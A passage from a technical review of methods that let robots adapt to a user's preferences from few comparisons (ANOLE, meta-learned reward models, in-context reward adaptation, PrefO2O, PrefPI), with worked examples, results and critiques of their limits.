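| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for 1,000 candidates | Candidates that ten answers can tell apart |
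|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 40 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 7 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 | 2 |

These are best cases, because the robot may have no pair of clips that splits the list evenly. A list of 1,000 is also short, since six criteria with ten possible weights each give a million candidates, which would take 20 error-free answers. But the robot doesn't have to separate candidates that call for the same behaviour. For example, owners with c at 1.5 and c at 3 both want four gentle moves.

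A learner can therefore adapt from ten answers only if it already has a lot of information about what the owner might want. FB-PbRL, for example, only has to estimate a few hundred numbers because it has learned beforehand where actions lead. The methods below get their prior knowledge from other tasks or other people.

### Searching a list of known preferences

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ANOLE, a method that treats the problem as a guessing game. One player thinks of something, and the other must find it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false.

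Before collecting any comparisons, ANOLE uses numerical rewards to train a simulated robot on many related tasks, such as running in different directions. This produces a policy with an extra input z, a list of five numbers that represents the task. A second network predicts, for any z, which of two clips a teacher with that goal would prefer. Adapting to a teacher then takes four steps.

1. ANOLE draws 18 candidates for z from the range it learned in training.
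2. It shows the teacher a pair of clips and records the answer.
3. It counts how many answers each candidate has failed to predict, and chooses the next pair.
4. After ten answers, it uses the candidate with the fewest wrong predictions.

The robot can act on the result at once, because the policy already covers every candidate.

The third step has to allow for wrong answers. ANOLE assumes that at most two of the ten answers are wrong. For each candidate, it counts the patterns of right and wrong answers still possible under that assumption. At the start there are 56: one with no errors, 10 with one error and 45 with two. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has 46 patterns left, and one that didn't has 10. A simple search would discard the candidate that predicted wrongly, even though the teacher may have made a mistake.

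The 18 candidates have 1,008 patterns in total. From 100 random pairs of clips, ANOLE picks the pair that would leave the fewest patterns if it received the less helpful answer. An ideal query halves the total, so ten ideal queries reduce it to about one. The list is limited to 18 candidates because a 19th would push the total above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated running and walking tasks, with ten answers per task from a program that was wrong 20% of the time. ANOLE did better than both the simple search and random queries. With error-free answers, the simple search did as well as ANOLE, so the advantage comes from tolerating errors. ANOLE doesn't tolerate all errors, though, and at a 20% error rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in 32% of cases.

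A person also gave 200 answers for each of three of the tasks and was wrong only 6.2% of the time. But the person judged the clips by a direction the researchers had assigned, not by personal taste. In two of the three tasks, the only question was whether the robot should go forwards or backwards, which one correct answer settles. Even if 20% of answers were wrong, the majority of nine answers would be right 98% of the time.

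The test goals came from the same family as the training goals. A new direction or speed is a new value of a criterion that ANOLE was trained on, so these control experiments don't test whether it can learn a new criterion.

### A reward model that is easy to adjust

A reward model can also learn from other tasks without a list of candidates. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, look for starting weights that a few answers can quickly adapt to a new task. They use an existing technique called model-agnostic meta-learning. Let ψ be the starting weights, Dᵢ the comparisons for training task i, and L the usual cross-entropy loss. One training step on task i changes the weights to

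ψᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and α sets the size of the step. The method then chooses ψ to minimise

Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ).

It therefore evaluates the starting weights by how well they work after the adjustment. In the room, the training tasks could be earlier owners with different values of c. All of them wanted the robot to reach its dock without wasting time, so good starting weights would already reflect that shared goal, and a new owner's answers would mainly be needed to adjust c.

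After each round of new answers, the reward model returns to its starting weights and adapts again to all the answers so far about the new task. Continuing from the previous round's weights worked less well. Otherwise, the robot learns much as it does with PEBBLE.

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each task had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled all 1.5 million comparisons using the true rewards. They then tested the method on six other Meta-World tasks, using a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons PEBBLE had used for each. Their method reached close to 100% success on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. On three tasks, halving the number of comparisons made little difference.

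Even a twentieth of PEBBLE's budget can be as many as 2,500 answers. People working at the pace of Christiano's contractors would also have needed at least 1,250 hours to answer the pre-training comparisons. The approach makes sense when past tasks come with rewards, or when many later users benefit from the same pre-training.

The gain was larger on a task with less to learn. A simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The pre-trained learner needed about 100 answers, whereas PEBBLE didn't come close with 1,000. The new speed lay between two training speeds, so the criterion was familiar and only its value was new. The robot-arm tests were somewhat harder because the objects and goals were new, but the arm still had to reach an object and move it somewhere.

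People could teach some of the tasks too. Four users each gave 48 answers to guide a simulated arm to an unknown point, and all four got better results with the pre-trained model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Users often couldn't tell apart the clips that the method had chosen by ensemble disagreement, so Hejna and Sadigh let them skip queries and added more randomly chosen ones.

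On a real robot arm, the pre-trained method ended closer to the goal than PEBBLE in all four tests. In the two reaching tests, it stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 11 and 13 cm for PEBBLE. But the researchers defined success as ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and 5 cm for pushing a block, and the pre-trained method's average error exceeded these limits in all four tests.

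### Inferring a preference from examples

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a transformer several of a person's answers and a new pair of options, and the transformer predicts the person's next answer. The methods described so far adapt by changing a list of numbers or a network's weights, whereas this one changes only the transformer's input. The transformer is first trained on many people's answers, from which it learns how to use examples to make predictions.

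The paper proves that this can fail for people unlike those in training, no matter how many examples they provide. Suppose every pair of options differs by one unit of a single feature, which a person values at θ. Each answer counts as +1 if the person prefers the option with more of the feature and −1 if not. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average answer is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4.

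The simplified transformer in the proof multiplies this average by a fixed number. If everyone in training had a θ of 1, the right number is 2.16. For a new person with a θ of 4, multiplying by 2.16 gives an estimate of only 2.1. The transformer would predict that this person chooses the option with more of the feature 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%. With several features, this kind of error can distort the trade-offs between them.

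The paper proves only that a transformer with one simplified layer cannot adapt to unseen preferences from comparisons alone, so its conclusion that such adaptation is impossible is too broad. Ordinary logistic regression on the same answers would recover a θ of 4, given enough of them.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to answer, since they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the value can be calculated as

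θ = average answer / (2 × average response time).

In that model's units, the average time is 0.23 if θ is 1 and 0.12 if θ is 4, so the formula gives the right value in both cases. The table shows how often GPT-2, a small language model trained for this purpose, predicted choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Data | Familiar preferences, answers only | New preferences, answers only | New preferences, answers and times |
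|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices | 93% | 69% | 88% |
| Food choices, 4 examples | 61% | 58% | 61% |
| Food choices, 8 examples | 68% | 63% | 67% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | 68% | 63% | 71% |

The food data came from 42 people, and the test held out a small group of them and used their preferences as the new ones. The model received each person's earlier ratings of every food and only had to infer how the person combined them when choosing between two gambles, so the test preferences were new weightings of known features.

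The paper focuses on language models, but neither experiment involved text, and no agent learned a policy. The theory also assumes that several people with identical preferences answer each query, so that their response times can be averaged. A single robot owner's response times would be noisier, and they would also depend on the length of the clips, which is unrelated to how strongly the owner prefers one clip.

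### Transferring preferences without new answers

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask people for their preferences on earlier tasks but not on the new one. They argue that people judge related tasks by similar standards. In most robot-arm tasks, for example, people like the arm to approach the object efficiently and handle it steadily.

The method first learns from earlier tasks, usually two or three, with 100 human answers for each. One network turns every clip into a short list of numbers, even if the clips come from different robots. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the difference between the two lists in each compared pair. A reward model learns from the same answers.

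The robot then practises the new task. PrefO2O matches its new pairs of clips with the labelled pairs by optimal transport, as VOTP does within one task. The matched pairs vote on which new clip is better, and their votes serve as the label. The weight of each label is

(winning share of the vote) × exp(−reconstruction error / average error on earlier tasks).

If one clip gets 80% of the vote and the error is average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If the error is twice the average, the weight falls to 0.11. Labels for unfamiliar kinds of behaviour therefore get less weight. The reward model keeps learning from the weighted labels while PEBBLE trains the policy.

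PrefO2O did better than the other transfer methods on eight simulated tasks. It sometimes matched or beat agents trained from scratch on the true reward, probably because it started with a useful reward model. When the earlier answers concerned a different robot, its success rate fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation stacked a cube in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for a method that matches raw trajectories, and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 1.

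Wang and colleagues also tried Hejna and Sadigh's method with only 100 answers per earlier task, plus 100 human answers about the new task. It performed poorly, which suggests that its earlier success depended on the large pre-training set.

These experiments change the task or the robot's body but not anyone's preferences, and the benchmark's reward still determines what counts as good. Without comparisons on the new task, PrefO2O can't detect that the user now wants something else. After a preference shift, it could save a robot from relearning the standards that stayed the same, but the robot would need new comparisons to learn what changed.

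### Reaching behaviour the robot almost never produces

Even a correct reward model may not be enough for the robot to adapt. The robot has learned to rush, so it almost never makes four gentle moves. A reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy by trial and error therefore has almost no chance of finding this crossing, which the new reward model would score highest.

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in generative robot policies. These policies learn from demonstrations and produce movements by refining random noise, much as an image generator produces a picture. The goal is to steer such a policy towards behaviour outside its "effective support", the set of trajectories that the policy produces with more than some tiny probability.

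PrefPI works in rounds and has no separate reward model.

1. The robot attempts the task several dozen times.
2. The teacher picks out the better attempts, typically the top 40%.
3. The policy learns to act in two modes. The preferred mode imitates only the chosen attempts, and the general mode imitates all successful attempts so far.
4. The robot exaggerates the difference between the two modes, and its next attempts start the next round.

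The fourth step uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. If u is the movement in general mode and v the movement in preferred mode, the robot moves by

u + w (v − u).

Suppose the teacher likes the robot to lift objects high, and at some point the general mode would raise the arm by 10 mm and the preferred mode by 12 mm. With w at 1, the robot imitates the preferred attempts and raises the arm by 12 mm. With w at 5, the value used in the main experiments, it raises the arm by 20 mm. The teacher can then choose the highest of these new attempts, so each round starts further from the original behaviour.

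Rho and colleagues prove that a larger w never lowers the behaviour's average value to the teacher, assuming that the general mode reproduces the current policy exactly. In practice, the general mode imitates successes from all rounds. This keeps the behaviour varied, but it means the proof does not cover the method as used.

One set of PrefPI experiments used π0.5, a large pre-trained policy that takes camera images and written instructions. In simulation, a formula ranked the attempts. After 320 attempts, the robot carried a bowl 65% higher than before, though the paper's introduction gives a larger change, from about 15 to 37 cm, so the exact size is unclear. The original policy's carrying heights varied by only about 7% around their average, so it would almost never have lifted the bowl that high. Tasks also became 25% to 38% faster within 400 attempts, but the most aggressive steering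 reduced success rates by 20% to 30%.

On a real robot arm, the policy needed 100 demonstrations just to learn to put a cube on a plate. PrefPI then produced these changes.

| Preference | Before | After | Attempts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cube higher | 10.7 cm | 19.8 cm | 150 |
| Finish sooner | 19.8 s | 10.8 s | 150 |

A third preference, for throwing the cube further, increased the distance about 4.5 times. The robot succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in most rounds. Three more rounds of lifting added only 0.6 cm.

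The lifting result is less extreme than the one in simulation. Heights on the real arm varied by 27% from the start, so if they followed a normal distribution, the original policy would have reached 19.8 cm about once in 1,000 attempts, which is still too rare to expect in a batch of 50. The method also takes more of the teacher's time than ten quick comparisons would, since watching 150 attempts at 20 seconds each takes about 50 minutes.

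Rho and colleagues compared PrefPI with other methods on three further simulated tasks, using smaller policies and equal numbers of judgements. PrefPI changed the behaviour most on two of them. Imitating the preferred attempts without exaggeration hardly changed the behaviour. On the third task, FDPP, which fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, produced a larger detour than PrefPI and succeeded more often, though it had twice as many attempts to learn from. PrefPI's success rate on that task fell to about 30%.

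Lack of variety in the original policy's behavior may explain that failure. Its detours on this task differed by only about 1%, so the teacher had little to choose between. A controlled test supports this explanation. The researchers trained two policies on demonstrations that lifted a bowl to 15 cm on average, but the heights ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm for the first policy and from 14 to 16 cm for the second. PrefPI increased the first policy's lift height to about 24 cm with more than 85% success, and the second's to about 20 cm with roughly 50% success.

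All these preferences concern control rather than language, and each is for more of something measurable. The preferred values are far outside the robot's experience, but the teacher could already see differences on these criteria in its first attempts. If the teacher preferred a behaviour with no intermediate steps, such as using the other side of a tool, they would have nothing to select in the early rounds.

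### When the new preference lies outside the family

Prior knowledge reduces the number of answers a learner needs by ruling out some preferences, but it may rule out the owner's new preference. ANOLE would then still return its best candidate. It could in principle detect the problem when every candidate has made too many wrong predictions, but ten answers are too few for this. If the answers were unrelated to all 18 candidates, and the candidates' predictions were unrelated to one another, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one candidate made no more than two wrong predictions. ANOLE makes its list of candidates as long as ten answers allow, so no answers are left to check the result.

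When a reward model is pre-trained, the new comparisons have to override what it learned from earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones. They saw a mild case of this when a person taught a robot to close a door. The easiest way is to slam the arm into the door, but the pre-trained model rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first. PEBBLE, whose reward model was not pre-trained, made considerable progress on this task, although it had failed completely at closing a window.

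PrefO2O gives less weight to labels for unfamiliar behaviour, but this doesn't help when preferences about familiar behaviour change. Suppose people have always preferred the arm to take the shortest path, and the owner now wants it to go around a sleeping baby. Direct paths are common in the earlier data, so PrefO2O would label them as better with high confidence. Wang and colleagues say that handling preferences that depend on entirely new aspects of behaviour is an open problem.

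A learner can test its assumptions by holding out some of the owner's answers. An adapted model that predicts 90% of answers correctly will get at least eight of ten held-out answers right 93% of the time, while a model that does no better than guessing will do so only 5% of the time. Ten extra answers are therefore a fairly good check, though a learner that adapts from ten answers then needs twenty. If the model fails, the learner has to collect enough answers to train without the prior knowledge, which can mean thousands for robot-arm tasks. The check also can't detect a new criterion, such as noise, that doesn't vary between the clips.
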